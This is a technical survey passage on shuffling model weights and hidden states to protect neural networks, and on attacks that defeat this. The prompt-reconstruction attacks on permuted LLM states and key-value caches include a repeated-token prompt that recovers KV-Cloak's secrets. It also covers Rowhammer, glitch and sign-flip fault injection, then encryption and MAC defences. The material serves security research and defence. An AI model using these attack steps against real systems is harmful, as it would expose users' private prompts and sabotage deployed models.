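Some designers use permutations to protect users from the company that runs the model. Cryptographic methods can do this by splitting every number into random-looking shares held by different parties, so that no party can read the numbers on its own. Multiplying by weights is reasonably fast on such shares, but non-linear functions are slow. *PermLLM* (2024) therefore uses cryptography for the multiplications and reveals the hidden states to one party, in permuted order, for the non-linear steps.

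STIP, another scheme from 2024, is closer to weight shuffling. The model's developer shuffles the weights and gives them to a server, and the user shuffles the channels of each input to match before sending it. The server can then compute the whole network without learning the true order of the weights or the inputs. Centaur builds on STIP and adds cryptography to most of the attention calculation, because the permutations of queries and keys cancel out there. The designers of all three schemes argue that there are too many possible orders for an attacker to search.

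Thomas and colleagues broke these permutations by making two changes to their attack. If a scheme permutes the channels of a hidden state, the attacker sorts the numbers in each hidden state before comparing them. The hidden states (0.7, −1.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7, −1.2) both become (−1.2, 0.3, 0.7), so he can find the right token without finding the permutation. If the scheme also shuffles the order of the tokens, he compares each candidate with all the remaining hidden states. Only one of them depends on the first token alone, only one on just the first two, and so on, so he can work out their order.

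The hardest case combined both, with a different channel order for each token. The attack still perfectly recovered 99.0% to 99.9% of the Gemma prompts and 97.6% to 98.9% of the Llama prompts, depending on the layer. These prompts had at most 50 tokens, but Thomas and colleagues report similar results from small tests on prompts with more than 200 tokens.

In STIP and Centaur, the server has only the permuted weights and lacks the embedding table, which gives the starting list of numbers for each token. The permuted weights are enough for the attack because they still produce the right values, in permuted order. Many models reuse the embedding table, with its rows and columns swapped, as their output layer, which the server has. If a model doesn't do this, the server can collect embeddings from the requests it receives.

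STIP and Centaur also argue mathematically that reconstructing the input would be difficult, because a permuted hidden state has, on average, a weaker statistical relationship with the input than a single random weighted sum of the input's numbers does. But an attacker only has to pick the right token from a finite vocabulary, and Thomas and colleagues show that even one such sum is very likely to differ between two candidate tokens.

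*Hidden No More* (2025), the conference version of this work, proposes a defence called Cascade, which divides the tokens among several parties so that none of them sees all the hidden states. Reordering fails because it leaves the values intact, so a better scheme has to withhold some of them, according to *Cascade*, a more technical explanation from Ritual, the company where Thomas and colleagues did the work. A party missing three consecutive tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have to try up to 10^15 combinations to match the next hidden state. Thomas and colleagues report that Cascade resists their own attack and earlier ones, but it doesn't have the guarantees of cryptography. It also depends on the parties not sharing what they have, since together they hold every hidden state.

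A client can also permute the vocabulary, giving each token a secret new number and reordering the embedding table to match. *DeepInvert* (2026) notes that this alone gives limited protection, because an attacker can match the reordered embeddings to public ones. AloePri, which Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, combines a secret vocabulary with noise and invertible matrices that change the weights throughout the model. On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters, it reduced accuracy by at most 3.5%, and several existing attacks recovered fewer than 5% of the tokens. This is much better than permutation alone, but an attack designed for AloePri could still succeed, as one did against ArrowCloak after it had withstood the existing attack on weights.

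### Permuted key-value caches

A language model saves the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. For LLaMA2-7B, the cache takes about 1 MiB per token at four bytes per number, so a 1,000-token conversation takes about 1 GiB. The TEEs that Yang and colleagues list for small devices have 15 to 32 MiB, so the cache has to stay outside the TEE. Yang and colleagues report repeating an earlier attack on such a cache on a Xiaomi 12 phone, where a malicious program read data that the GPU had left in its local memory.

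KV-Shield stores the keys and values with their channels permuted. The KV-Shield paper states that an attacker can't reconstruct the conversation from them, but it doesn't test this. KV-Shield draws the permutation when the model starts and then keeps it, so one known token could reveal it. In the first layer, a token's value vector depends only on the token and the weights. An attacker with a copy of the public model can calculate this vector for a known token, such as one from an app's standard opening instructions, and compare it with the permuted version in the cache. If no two numbers in the vector are equal, the comparison reveals that layer's permutation. The attacker could also identify tokens without the permutation, by sorting the numbers in each of the layer's cached value vectors and comparing them with sorted vectors for the whole vocabulary.

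The tested version of KV-Shield was also too slow to use. With 4,096 channels, restoring the order of one attention result took 4.3 seconds in an emulated TEE. A model with 32 such layers would need more than two minutes per token. Yang and colleagues implemented the permutation with simple loops, so better code should be much faster.

Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, reconstructed prompts from unprotected caches and criticised KV-Shield's fixed order as open to statistical analysis. Their own design, KV-Cloak, divides the cache into blocks, usually of 16 tokens, and draws a fresh token order for each block. It stores each block V as

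C = SP(VM + A)

where V has one row per token, P is the fresh row order, and M and S are secret matrices that mix the columns and the rows. A is a marker, a secret list of numbers added to one row so that the authorised device can work out P later. Only P changes from block to block.

Each block of 16 rows can be shuffled into 16!, or about 21 trillion, orders, but in *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found an input that leaves only 16 distinguishable results. The attacker submits a prompt that repeats one token. Every row of V is then identical in the first layer, so shuffling the rows changes only the marker's position. For example, if three tokens all have the row (2, 5) and the marker is (1, 1), one row becomes (3, 6), and the six possible orders produce only three distinguishable results.

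Subtracting one of these results from another removes the repeated token and leaves only the effect of moving the marker. The attacker calculates the marker and the columns of S from these differences. He knows which token he repeated, so he can also calculate M. Prompts of 2,048 tokens revealed everything in all 100 trials, prompts of 1,024 tokens in 60, and prompts of 512 tokens in none.

The attacker can then undo S and M in another user's blocks and look up each row in a list of value vectors for the vocabulary. In 3,000 real prompts and eleven public models, Yi and colleagues identified every token in every complete block they tested. They did not learn the order of the tokens within a block, and when they used a language model to guess it, only 28.6% of the tokens ended up in the right place. Even without the order, knowing the surrounding text let them pick the right password, card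 number or other private value from 100 candidates with 97.5% accuracy.

The attacker needs read access to the cache, and the attacker's prompt and the victim's must use the same S, M and marker. When Yi and colleagues changed these three secrets, the old calculation recovered only 0.412% of the tokens, but a new repeated-token prompt restored recovery to 100%. They conclude that caches need authenticated encryption instead.

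## Why does shuffling not stop fault injection?

Shuffling doesn't stop fault injection because it gives the device no way to detect a damaged weight. The device puts the damaged weight in its place and computes with it like any other. A secret order makes it harder to hit a particular weight, but many attacks don't need to, and an attacker can sometimes find the most damaging places to inject faults without knowing the order.

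### How faults happen and what one bit can do

The software attack mentioned at the start, Rowhammer, repeatedly accesses some rows of a DRAM chip to flip bits in a nearby row. The attacker needs neither physical access nor permission to write to the victim's memory. Attackers usually run a program on the same machine, but the ThrowHammer attack of 2018 worked over a network.

Other methods can disturb the computation itself. A chip's clock allows a fixed time for each step. A clock glitch shortens that time, so the chip saves a result before its circuits have finished computing it. A voltage glitch briefly lowers the supply voltage, which slows the circuits and causes the same kind of error. An electromagnetic pulse from a coil near the chip induces currents in the chip's wires, which can change a result or a stored bit.

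The damage depends on which bit changes. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a whole number e, and 23 mantissa bits that form a whole number m. Its value is normally

(−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × (1 + m/2^23)

For the weight 0.5, s and m are 0 and e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit changes e to 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the sign bit instead changes the weight to −0.5, and flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes it to about 0.50000006, a difference too small to matter in practice.

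Eight-bit integers limit the damage because they only range from −128 to 127. The top bit counts as −128, so flipping it changes 5 (00000101) to −128 + 5 = −123 (10000101).

### Why the device uses the damaged weight

A device needs redundancy to detect an error, meaning extra information that must agree with the data. Shuffling adds none. Any list of numbers could be a correctly shuffled layer, so the device has nothing to check the numbers against.

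Shuffling changes which weight an attacker hits, but doesn't repair the damaged weight. In the earlier example, the matrix W has the rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 3, 1) and (4, 1, 0), and the input (1, 2, 3) gives (7, 9, 6). Suppose the owner swaps rows 1 and 3 and stores the weights as eight-bit integers. An attacker flips the top bit of the first stored number, turning 4 into −124. The device moves this row back to third place and computes (7, 9, −122). Without shuffling, the same flip would have turned 1 into −127 and changed the first output to −121.

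For random flips, shuffling makes no difference to the odds. Let a layer have N weights, and let D(i) be the accuracy the network loses if the attacker flips a certain bit, such as the top one, in weight i. The owner stores weight i at position π(i). The attacker hits a random position J, with all N positions equally likely. He damages weight i exactly when J = π(i), so

P(weight i is damaged) = P(J = π(i)) = 1/N

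Without shuffling, a random flip also has a 1/N probability of hitting any given weight. In both cases, the chance of losing a given amount of accuracy d is the number of weights with D(i) = d, divided by N. Shuffling therefore leaves the whole distribution of damage unchanged, not just the average. This also holds for several flips, because a permutation turns a random set of positions into an equally random set of weights.

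Real faults are not perfectly uniform. Many DRAM cells flip in only one direction, and the data in nearby cells affects how easily they flip. A glitch can also corrupt several neighbouring weights at once, and shuffling might spread those weights over many outputs. Shuffling could therefore change the damage somewhat, but there is no general reason to expect it to be smaller.

If the owner draws π at random and the attacker deliberately hits position j, each weight again has a 1/N chance of being there. Shuffling can therefore at best turn an aimed fault into a random one, so its value depends on how much harm random faults do.

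### Random flips in GPU memory

A random bit flip can ruin a network if it hits a weight's top exponent bit. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They assumed that the attacker and the victim take turns using the same GPU and that its error correction is off. The attacker first looks for bits that flip in his own memory. He then releases a block that contains one, and the memory manager gives that block to the victim's network.

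The team found only eight such bits in four banks of memory, but two of them lined up with the top exponent bit of 16-bit weights. Flipping this bit multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. One flip reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. Two other flips hit mantissa bits and lowered the average accuracy of five image networks only from 71.26% to 71.24%.

In each attempt, the attacker moved the network by a random distance in memory, so the same faulty cell damaged a different weight, which he did not choose. The best of the first two attempts reduced accuracy by 20% on average, and the best of the first eight by more than 99%. Fifty attempts took about half an hour. This procedure does not depend on the order of the weights, so it should work equally well on a shuffled network, though the team did not test one.

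Later attacks have made flippable bits much easier to find. *GPUHammer* found about 16 per gigabyte. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found about 114,000 per gigabyte on the same type of card, and between 72,000 and 378,000 across four types. Earlier GPU attacks spent as much time on decoy rows, which divert the memory's built-in protection, as on the rows next to the victim's. GPUThor accesses those neighbouring rows more often.

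So many bits flip that the error correction on these cards is no longer a sufficient defence. It can correct one wrong bit in every 16 bytes and detect two. With correction switched off, GPUThor found 387 places on the four cards where two bits flipped within 16 bytes, and two places where three did. With correction switched on, some triple errors went undetected, and the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, each of which stopped the GPU until someone reset it.

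The team also used such errors to gain control of the system. An attacker with that control could change the weights directly, without causing more faults.

These results apply to cards with GDDR6 memory. GPUHammer found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory, but error correction inside that memory may have hidden some.

Random changes to other bits do much less harm. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped the signs of random weights in 48 image networks. For many of them, even 100,000 flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. But a single random flip of a top exponent bit reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 30 billion weights, to 6% on mathematics questions. A secret order therefore protects better against sign flips than against exponent flips.

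### Errors in the computation

A fault during computation can produce a wrong result even when every stored weight is correct. Ordoñez and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing DNN Accelerator Integrity via Selective and Permuted Recomputation*, describe an attack on a network's last layer that needs no knowledge of its weights. The accelerator computes the scores for the classes in order, so the attacker can choose which ones to disturb by timing a clock glitch. For class c out of C, he waits until

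T_start + (c/C) × (T_end − T_start)

where T_start and T_end are the times at which the layer begins and ends. For example, if a layer with 1,000 classes starts after 900 microseconds and takes 100, he glitches the clock at about 946 microseconds to disturb the scores near class 464.

The accelerator computes 8, 12 or 16 scores at once, so one glitch affects several classes. Some of their scores jump close to the highest possible value, and the network outputs one of these classes. In the original attack, a glitch of ten clock cycles made the network assign 80% to 90% of inputs to the intended range of classes.

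A device that restores the order of its weights before computing still processes the classes in the usual order, so the formula works for this attacker. If the device instead computes the last layer in a fixed shuffled order, the formula no longer gives the right class. The attacker can still try glitches at different times and note which class the network outputs. He only has to do this once because the order stays the same.

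Ordoñez and Yang change the order of the computation by dividing the scores into g groups and computing group (a + i·s) mod g at step i, counting from 0. The starting group a is random, and the step size s has no common factor with g. With eight groups, a = 6 and s = 5, the order is 6, 3, 0, 5, 2, 7, 4, 1. The attacker no longer knows which group an injected fault will hit, but the fault still causes an error.

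Shuffling hides the attacker's target but can't detect errors, so the accelerator also recomputes any group with suspiciously high scores, after a random delay so that the attacker can't easily spoil both calculations. If the two results differ, it can keep the one closer to zero, or compute the group a third time and take the middle value. In tests on three image networks, this restored 90% to 95% of the original accuracy and added less than 1.61% to the running time.

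### Faults in the key or the permutation

Shuffling also gives an attacker a new target, the key. A bit flip in the key can misplace a whole layer's weights, whereas a flip in one weight changes only that weight. The following effects are inferred from how the schemes work, not from experiments with damaged keys.

In *Chaotic Weights*, the key contains τ, the number of times the owner applied the cat map. Suppose τ is 5, or 101 in binary, and a fault changes it to 001. The device then undoes one step instead of five and computes with a layer that is still four steps out of order. In the accuracy tests, the number of steps had little effect on how much accuracy fell, so one flipped key bit could lower the device's accuracy as much as the whole shuffle is meant to lower a thief's.

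Pan and colleagues' scheme should be just as sensitive, because the key sets the starting value of the logistic map. A small error in that value grows with each step until the sequence no longer resembles the correct one, and the device would then put most of the weights in the wrong places. Goldstein and colleagues' swaps are less fragile, since one wrong key bit misplaces only one pair of filters per layer, but this happens in every layer because all layers share the key.

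A fault in a stored list of positions usually does less damage. If one bit changes in a row's position, the device puts that row where another belongs and leaves the row's correct place empty or filled with old data, but most of the layer stays correct.

Most schemes keep the key on the chip, where Rowhammer on external memory can't reach it. A clock or voltage glitch might still change the key while the device loads it or calculates the permutation. If the device then reuses the wrong permutation, a brief fault affects later runs too. Adding shuffling without checking the key may therefore make the device easier to disable.

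### Attackers who choose the bit

Shuffling is more useful against attackers who work out in advance which weight to damage. The best-known method, the bit-flip attack, uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's error changes when each weight changes slightly. The attacker calculates the gradient on their own copy of the network with some sample data, flips the bit that should do the most harm, and repeats. Ordoñez and Yang report that such attacks need only 3 to 24 flips to reduce a network to random guessing. The attacker must know the whole model and have part of the training data.

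Suppose the attacker's calculation selects the weight in row 3, column 1. If the owner has secretly moved that weight, the attacker doesn't know which memory cell to target. The attacker can't calculate a useful gradient from the shuffled weights either, because the network doesn't work with the weights in that order. A secret permutation therefore hinders someone who has a copy of the true model and can run Rowhammer on the device, but can't read its memory.

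An attacker who can also read the memory may locate the weight by comparing the stored rows with the true ones. If he has only a related public model, he may still recover the permutation by matching rows, as Wang and colleagues did with stolen models.

Galil and colleagues describe a simpler method that doesn't require the correct order, a working copy or any data. The attacker flips the signs of the weights with the largest absolute values in the first ten layers. In convolution layers, the attacker flips at most one weight per kernel, because a second flip can partly cancel the first.

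They explain the choice with a standard approximation. Reversing the sign of a weight θ changes it by 2θ. In a trained network, the error rises roughly with the square of a small change, so the increase is about

½ × H × (2θ)² = 2Hθ²

where H measures how sharply the error rises when that weight changes. If H is similar for all the weights in a layer, a weight that is twice as large does about four times as much damage. Sign flips are not always small changes, so this is a guide for choosing weights, not a prediction of accuracy.

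Faults in early layers do more damage because later layers process the resulting errors further. In ShuffleNetV2, a small image network, flipping the largest weight in the whole network reduced accuracy by only 0.13%, while flipping the largest weight in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%.

The method also works on large networks. Two sign flips in the first five blocks of Qwen3-30B-A3B reduced its accuracy on 50 mathematics questions from 78% to zero, while 27 random sign flips in the same blocks left it at 70%. An eight-bit version of ResNet-50 lost 99.7% of its accuracy after eight chosen flips. The layers to target differ between networks. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, 30 flips in the first five blocks reduced accuracy by only 2.3%, but 14 flips chosen from all layers reduced it to zero.

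Galil and colleagues' method should also work on a shuffled network, though they did not attack one. Shuffling moves weights without changing their size, and most schemes keep each layer's weights together. In the earlier example, the largest weight is 4 whether its row comes first or last. An attacker who can read and change the memory can find that weight and reverse its sign, and the device will then use −4 where the 4 belongs.

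Schemes that also change the stored values, such as Pan and colleagues', make this harder because the largest stored number may not be the largest weight. This protection comes from hiding the values, not from moving them. The attacker also needs precise access to the memory. Even GPUThor could flip only about one bit in 75,000 on the A6000, so a Rowhammer attacker might have to move the network many times before a chosen bit landed on a suitable cell.

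### Searching by the network's answers

An attacker can also find places where faults do damage by trial and error, without reading any weights. In *Deep-Dup*, Rakin, Luo and colleagues (2020) tested this on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reprogram. They assumed that two customers share one chip and its power supply, which cloud providers did not yet offer.

The attacker fills his part of the chip with circuits that suddenly draw a lot of power. This lowers the voltage while the victim's accelerator is loading weights from external memory, so the data arrives late. The receiver then reads one package of weights twice and misses part or all of the next. For example, it might receive 2, 2, 5 instead of 2, −1, 5. The network then computes with the wrong weights, even though the stored ones remain correct.

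To find the best moments for a glitch, the attacker uses an evolutionary search:

1. He chooses a set of random moments during the transfer.
2. He causes a fault at each one and measures how much worse the network's answers become.
3. He calculates new moments from the old ones and keeps those that do more harm.
4. After many trials, he adds the best moment to his attack and searches for another.

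The search needs only some sample inputs, the network's output scores, and a sensor that detects when the chip is loading weights. By injecting faults into 20 packages out of 23 million, the attacker made ResNet-50 misclassify all the test pictures of ostriches, and one fault was enough to ruin MobileNetV2.

A fixed secret order doesn't prevent this search, because the attacker looks for a moment in the transfer, not for a particular row and column. If shuffling moves the most important weight from package 1,000 to another package, the weight arrives in that other package in every run. The attacker can still find the most harmful package, but the search might take longer if shuffling separates harmful packages that used to be close together, since the attacker calculates new moments to try from earlier ones.

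### DeepShuffle

*DeepShuffle*, by Luo, Rakin and colleagues, counters this by changing, before every run, the order in which the accelerator loads the weights. A package that contained an important weight in one run will probably contain a different weight in the next. The attacker's measurements then no longer refer to the same weights, which makes his search much less useful.

DeepShuffle uses the matched shuffling described earlier, so the network still gives the correct answer. It leaves the weights in place in memory and changes only the list of addresses from which the accelerator loads them, and it needs no retraining.

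The team repeated the Deep-Dup attack on an open-source accelerator design. The attacker added one more fault in each round. The table shows the accuracy after attacks meant to spoil all answers, each limited to 1,000 rounds.

| Network | Accuracy before attack | Without DeepShuffle | With DeepShuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 90.13% | 11.98% after 241 rounds | 72.8% after 1,000 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 11.8% after 68 | 11.8% after 456 |
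| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.5% | 0.22% after 213 | 6.84% after 1,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.78% | 0.52% after 374 | 60.7% after 1,000 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 71.13% | 0.13% after 2 | 1.88% after 20 |

DeepShuffle protected VGG-11 and ResNet-50 fairly well, but it only delayed the attacks on ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2. ResNet-18 was left right less than 7% of the time, which makes it useless, though Luo and colleagues count it as a success because its accuracy stayed higher than without the defence. These differences fit the limit derived above, because shuffling can make the faults random, but smaller networks tolerate fewer random faults.

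The defence worked better against an attacker who wanted to spoil only one class. Without it, VGG-11's accuracy on pictures of ships fell from 93.2% to 1.8% after 434 rounds. With it, VGG-11's accuracy was 95% after 1,000 rounds, and ResNet-20's was still 69.75%.

Choosing a new order for every run added between 2.42% and 2.83% to the running time of four ResNets. For ResNet-18, this was 12.1 milliseconds on top of 500. The percentage could be higher on a faster accelerator, but that was not tested. Changing the order less often weakens the defence considerably. In one test on ResNet-20, the attacker needed 16 rounds without the defence, 193 when the order changed every run, 93 when it changed every second run, and 73 when it changed every fifth.

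An attacker can compensate by testing more candidates in each round. The most thorough search reduced the rounds needed to defeat the protected ResNet-20 from 456 to 106, but required running the network about 27 million times. The successful attack with the fewest runs took 1,167,360 with DeepShuffle and 163,840 without it, so the defence multiplied the runs needed by about seven but did not prevent the attack. The conference's reviewers also noted that DeepShuffle becomes less effective against stronger attackers, and questioned whether it would stop attacks other than Deep-Dup.

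### What a changing order still misses

DeepShuffle and a fixed secret order protect against different attackers. DeepShuffle leaves the stored weights in their usual places, so a thief who copies the memory gets a working network. A fixed secret order can make that copy useless, but the sequence is the same in every run, which helps the output-guided attacker.

DeepShuffle also does little against Rowhammer, because it leaves the weights in place in memory. If an attacker changes a stored weight from 5 to −123, the accelerator may load it first in one run and last in another, but always multiplies it by its matching input. The error stays in the network until someone reloads the correct weight. Luo and colleagues expect their approach to also help against gradient-guided bit flips, but an attacker who knows the model can still find the chosen weight at its usual address. To hide the weight,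 the owner would have to move it in memory.

DeepShuffle also does not stop the timed attack on the last layer. Luo and colleagues recommend leaving that layer's outputs in order so that they still match their class names. If the accelerator computes them in that order, the attacker can still choose a class by timing the glitch.

An owner could store the weights in a fixed secret order and also change the loading order for every run. This would make copying and output-guided searches harder, but random flips would do as much damage as before. The device would still need a check on the weights and the computation, such as a checksum, to detect these flips.

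## What would encryption cost instead, and what must be added for inputs and faults?

Published estimates of how much encryption slows an accelerator range from under 2% to 60%, mostly because they are based on different designs. Encryption can protect inputs as well as weights, and a check value stored with each block of data lets the device detect faults in memory. Neither prevents side-channel leaks or glitches during computation, so a device exposed to those needs further measures.

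### Authenticated encryption step by step

Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *GuardNN*, describe how secure processors usually protect off-chip memory. The chip encrypts a block's memory address PA and a version number VN with a secret key K. This produces a random-looking string of bits, called a pad, which the chip combines with the data U:

V = U ⊕ AES_K(PA || VN)

The symbol || joins two numbers end to end, and ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The chip writes V to memory. To read the data, it calculates the same pad and applies ⊕ again. For example, the weight 5 is 00000101 in binary. With the pad 10110010, the chip stores 10110111, and applying the pad again gives 00000101. The chip can calculate the pad while it waits for the memory, so the two delays overlap.

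Equal weights at different addresses get different pads, so encryption also hides the histogram and the other invariants that shuffling leaves visible. The chip raises the version number each time it writes to a block, because reusing a pad would let a thief combine the two stored values and cancel the pad.

Encryption of this kind does not protect against bit flips. If an attacker flips the top bit of the stored 10110111, the chip reads 00110111 and decrypts it to 10000101, which is −123. Flipping the top bit of an unencrypted 5 also gives −123.

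To detect such changes, the chip stores a message authentication code (MAC) with each block:

MAC = H_K′(V || PA || VN)

H is a function that nobody can calculate without a second key, K′. The chip recalculates the code on every read and compares it with the stored one. If the code has 56 bits, an attacker who changes the data has a 1 in 2^56 chance of guessing the new code. Because the formula includes the address, the check also fails if someone moves a valid block to another address.

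An attacker could still save a block with its version number and code, and put all three back later, when they would still match each other. In a hospital device, this replay attack could replace the current patient's activations with an earlier patient's. The chip therefore needs a tamper-proof record of the latest version numbers. Secure processors usually build a Merkle tree, in which one code covers a group of version numbers, another covers a group of those codes, and so on up to a single code stored on the chip. Checking one block can take several extra reads.

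Intel's SGX stores a 56-bit version number for every 64-byte block, which adds 11% to the data. The MACs and the tree take up further space.

A MAC detects a fault but can't repair it. The chip has to stop or reload the data, so an attacker who can flip bits can still put the device out of service.

### Why the cost figures disagree

Che and Wang justify DNNCloak partly by saying that full encryption reduces overall performance by more than 50%. They take this figure from *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020), which simulated an NVIDIA GTX480 graphics card. Memory of this type delivers more than 160 GB/s, but the simulated card could decrypt only 48 GB/s because each of its six memory controllers had one encryption engine that handles 8 GB/s.

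In these simulations, encryption reduced instructions per clock cycle by 45% to 54% for matrix multiplication, but by 30% to 38% for three whole image networks. The figure Che and Wang repeat is therefore close to the worst result for a single operation. With encryption but no MACs, the networks took 39% to 60% longer to run. These results are good evidence of how much encryption slows a chip with too few encryption engines. Zuo and colleagues didn't add more engines because each one takes up over a square millimetre.

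GuardNN avoids most of the extra memory traffic because inference accesses memory in a predictable pattern. The weights don't change, so they can all share one version number. The accelerator writes each layer's activations once per input, so it can form their version number from the input count and the layer number. These few counters fit on the chip, where an attacker can't replace them, so the chip no longer needs version numbers stored in external memory or a tree to protect them. GuardNN also stores one MAC for every 512 bytes, the amount the accelerator reads at a time, instead of one for every 64.

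Hua and colleagues added three encryption engines to an open-source accelerator on a reprogrammable chip. Across four networks, throughput fell by between 0.27% (AlexNet) and 1.83% (a ResNet). The prototype encrypted data but did not use MACs. In simulations that included them, inference took less than 2% longer, compared with 29% longer under the conventional scheme.

The conventional scheme's overhead also depended on the accelerator's spare memory bandwidth. AlexNet took 44% longer with one memory channel, 20% longer with two and 4% longer with four.

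The two groups also start from very different encryption circuits. Hua and colleagues estimate that 344 small engines could keep up with the 34 GB/s memory of Google's first TPU, an AI accelerator. The engines would add 0.3% to the chip's area and 1.8% to its power consumption. They process more than five times as much data per square millimetre as any engine Zuo and colleagues list.

*MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same ideas to other accelerators, including video decoders, and reports less than 1% overhead for both running and training neural networks. DNNCloak appeared two years later, but its comparison with full encryption leaves out this method, which has much lower overhead.

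How a designer divides the data into blocks also affects performance. Accelerators process data in pieces called tiles, and one layer may write its output in strips that the next layer reads in squares. If each strip has one MAC and a square overlaps two strips, the chip must fetch both entire strips to check the square. SecureLoop, described in a survey by Lee and colleagues, searches for the best combination of tiles and blocks. It improved performance by up to 33% on the same accelerator.

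Larger blocks need fewer MACs. *Seculator* (2022) says GuardNN's MACs take up too much memory, and uses far fewer. But *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) says a single MAC per layer can cause redundant work and unreliable checks when neighbouring layers divide the data differently, so it combines MACs for blocks, tiles and whole layers. *SeDA* (2025) also checks data at several levels and reports almost no slowdown from doing so.

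### Checking a language model's weights

Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of integrity checks for language models with four-bit weights in *SILK*. Their design hides most of the check bits inside the weights. A group of 512 weights carries 36 check bits, which the owner embeds by changing the last bit of a few weights while converting the model to four bits. The conversion software picks the changes that do the least harm and adjusts later weights to compensate.

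In TinyLlama, a small language model, placing the check bits in fixed positions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 29.5%. With chosen positions and compensation, the increase was 0.07%. The only data stored separately is a 16-byte code for every 8 KiB of weights, an overhead of 0.2%.

The accelerator may start computing with a group of weights once that group and the next have passed their checks. It keeps the results on the chip until the 16-byte code has confirmed the whole 8 KiB. In a circuit simulation, reading all half a billion weights of a model took 0.41% longer than without protection, compared with 1.95% longer for a design with separate MACs.

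Qi and colleagues don't encrypt anything, so this overhead is for integrity checking alone. The checking circuit and its buffers take up 25% of the small accelerator they tested. The accelerator's memory connection was also slow, at 2.4 GB/s (four bytes per cycle at the circuit's 600 MHz clock). At 16 bytes per cycle, the overhead rose to 1.07%, assuming a faster cipher circuit that they have not yet shown to work at the required speed.

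### What fast memory does to the cost

Lee and colleagues warn that these low figures may not hold for faster memory. A chip can avoid a slowdown by running many encryption engines in parallel, but more engines take up more area and use more energy. An engine that handles 16 bytes per cycle at 1 GHz processes 16 GB/s. Memory that delivers 1 TB/s therefore needs 63 such engines (1,000 / 16 = 62.5), and memory that delivers 8 TB/s needs 500.

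Memory of 1 TB/s is about 29 times as fast as that TPU's, so scaling up the TPU estimate gives about 31 square millimetres and 39 watts for the small engines in the same 28-nanometre process. A newer process should reduce both figures, but encryption at this speed would still take substantial area and power, and the argument for something lighter is strongest here.

The fastest memory is usually inside the processor's package, where a bus probe can't reach it. The exposed memory of small devices is slow enough that a few encryption engines can keep up with it.

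In-memory computing chips are a separate case because they can't decrypt their weights before using them. Lee and colleagues describe designs that combine each stored weight with a secret bit string and cancel the secret through the input. The main overhead is that the chip must generate as many secret bits as the model has weight bits. Another approach splits every weight into two random-looking parts, one for the chip and one for a trusted processor, which doubles the computation. Shuffling is more competitive on these chips than on accelerators with external memory.

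### Protecting inputs without encrypting the weights

An owner could keep the weights shuffled and encrypt only the inputs and activations. In a language model running small or medium batches, weights make up 90% to 99% of the memory traffic, so only the remaining 1% to 10% would need encryption. At 1 TB/s of total traffic, this would take one to seven encryption engines instead of 63. The savings would be smaller for image networks. The first layer of VGG-16, for example, has only 1,728 weights but produces 3.2 million activations per picture.

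Encrypting the activations also protects the weights, because anyone who can read a layer's true inputs and outputs can solve for its weights. Suppose an attacker sees an output of 1 for the input (1, 0, 0), 0 for (0, 1, 0) and 7 for (1, 2, 3). The first two weights are then 1 and 0, and the third is (7 − 1 − 0) / 3 = 2. Zuo and colleagues give this as the reason encrypting weights alone isn't enough. The same attack works on an accelerator that restores shuffled weights and writes plain activations to memory, since the attacker can solve for the weights from enough different inputs without knowing the permutation.

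The protection also has to begin before the input reaches the accelerator. In GuardNN, the user and the accelerator agree on a key, and the user encrypts the input before sending it, so the host computer never has the unencrypted input. For VGG, setting up the connection took 25 ms, importing a picture took 0.05 ms, and inference took 111 ms. Encrypting and signing the result took another 7 ms, but the accelerator can do both while it processes the next picture.

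### Encrypting only some of the weights

Zuo and colleagues' SEAL encrypts about half of the weights in most layers. It groups the weights by the input channel they multiply, adds up the absolute values in each group, and encrypts the groups with the largest sums. It also encrypts the matching input channels, so that nobody can solve for the hidden weights. It completely encrypts the first two convolution layers, the last convolution layer and the final fully connected layer. SEAL reduced instructions per cycle by only 5% to 7%.

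Zuo and colleagues tested its security with a retraining attack on CIFAR-10, much like the one Che and Wang later used. The thief kept the visible weights fixed and trained the missing ones. With everything encrypted, he reached about 75% accuracy, compared with 94% for the original. With 20% of the weights encrypted he reached 80%, and with 40% or more he did no better than with full encryption.

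If the owner fine-tuned the network from a public model, a thief who had that model could use its weights in place of the encrypted ones. Zuo and colleagues did not test this, and attacks using such models defeated shuffling schemes that had passed similar retraining tests. SEAL is also unsuitable for private data, because it assumes that the attacker already knows the inputs and it leaves many activation channels unencrypted. It does not detect changes to any of the weights.

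### Checksums and parity

A checksum can detect damaged weights with less computation than a MAC. The simplest one adds up a group of weights and compares the total with a stored value. It needs no key, so an attacker can choose bit flips that leave the total unchanged. For example, the eight-bit weights 5 and −3 add up to 2. Flipping the top bit of each turns them into −123 and 125, which also add up to 2. An attacker who can write to the stored checksum can also replace it with one that matches the altered weights.

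*RADAR* (2021) makes this harder by masking the weights before adding them and by grouping weights that lie some distance apart. With a distance of 8, one group contains weights 0, 8, 16 and so on. The chip keeps the distance secret, so the attacker doesn't know which weights share a checksum. The secret order helps by making the check harder to evade, but detection still depends on the checksum.

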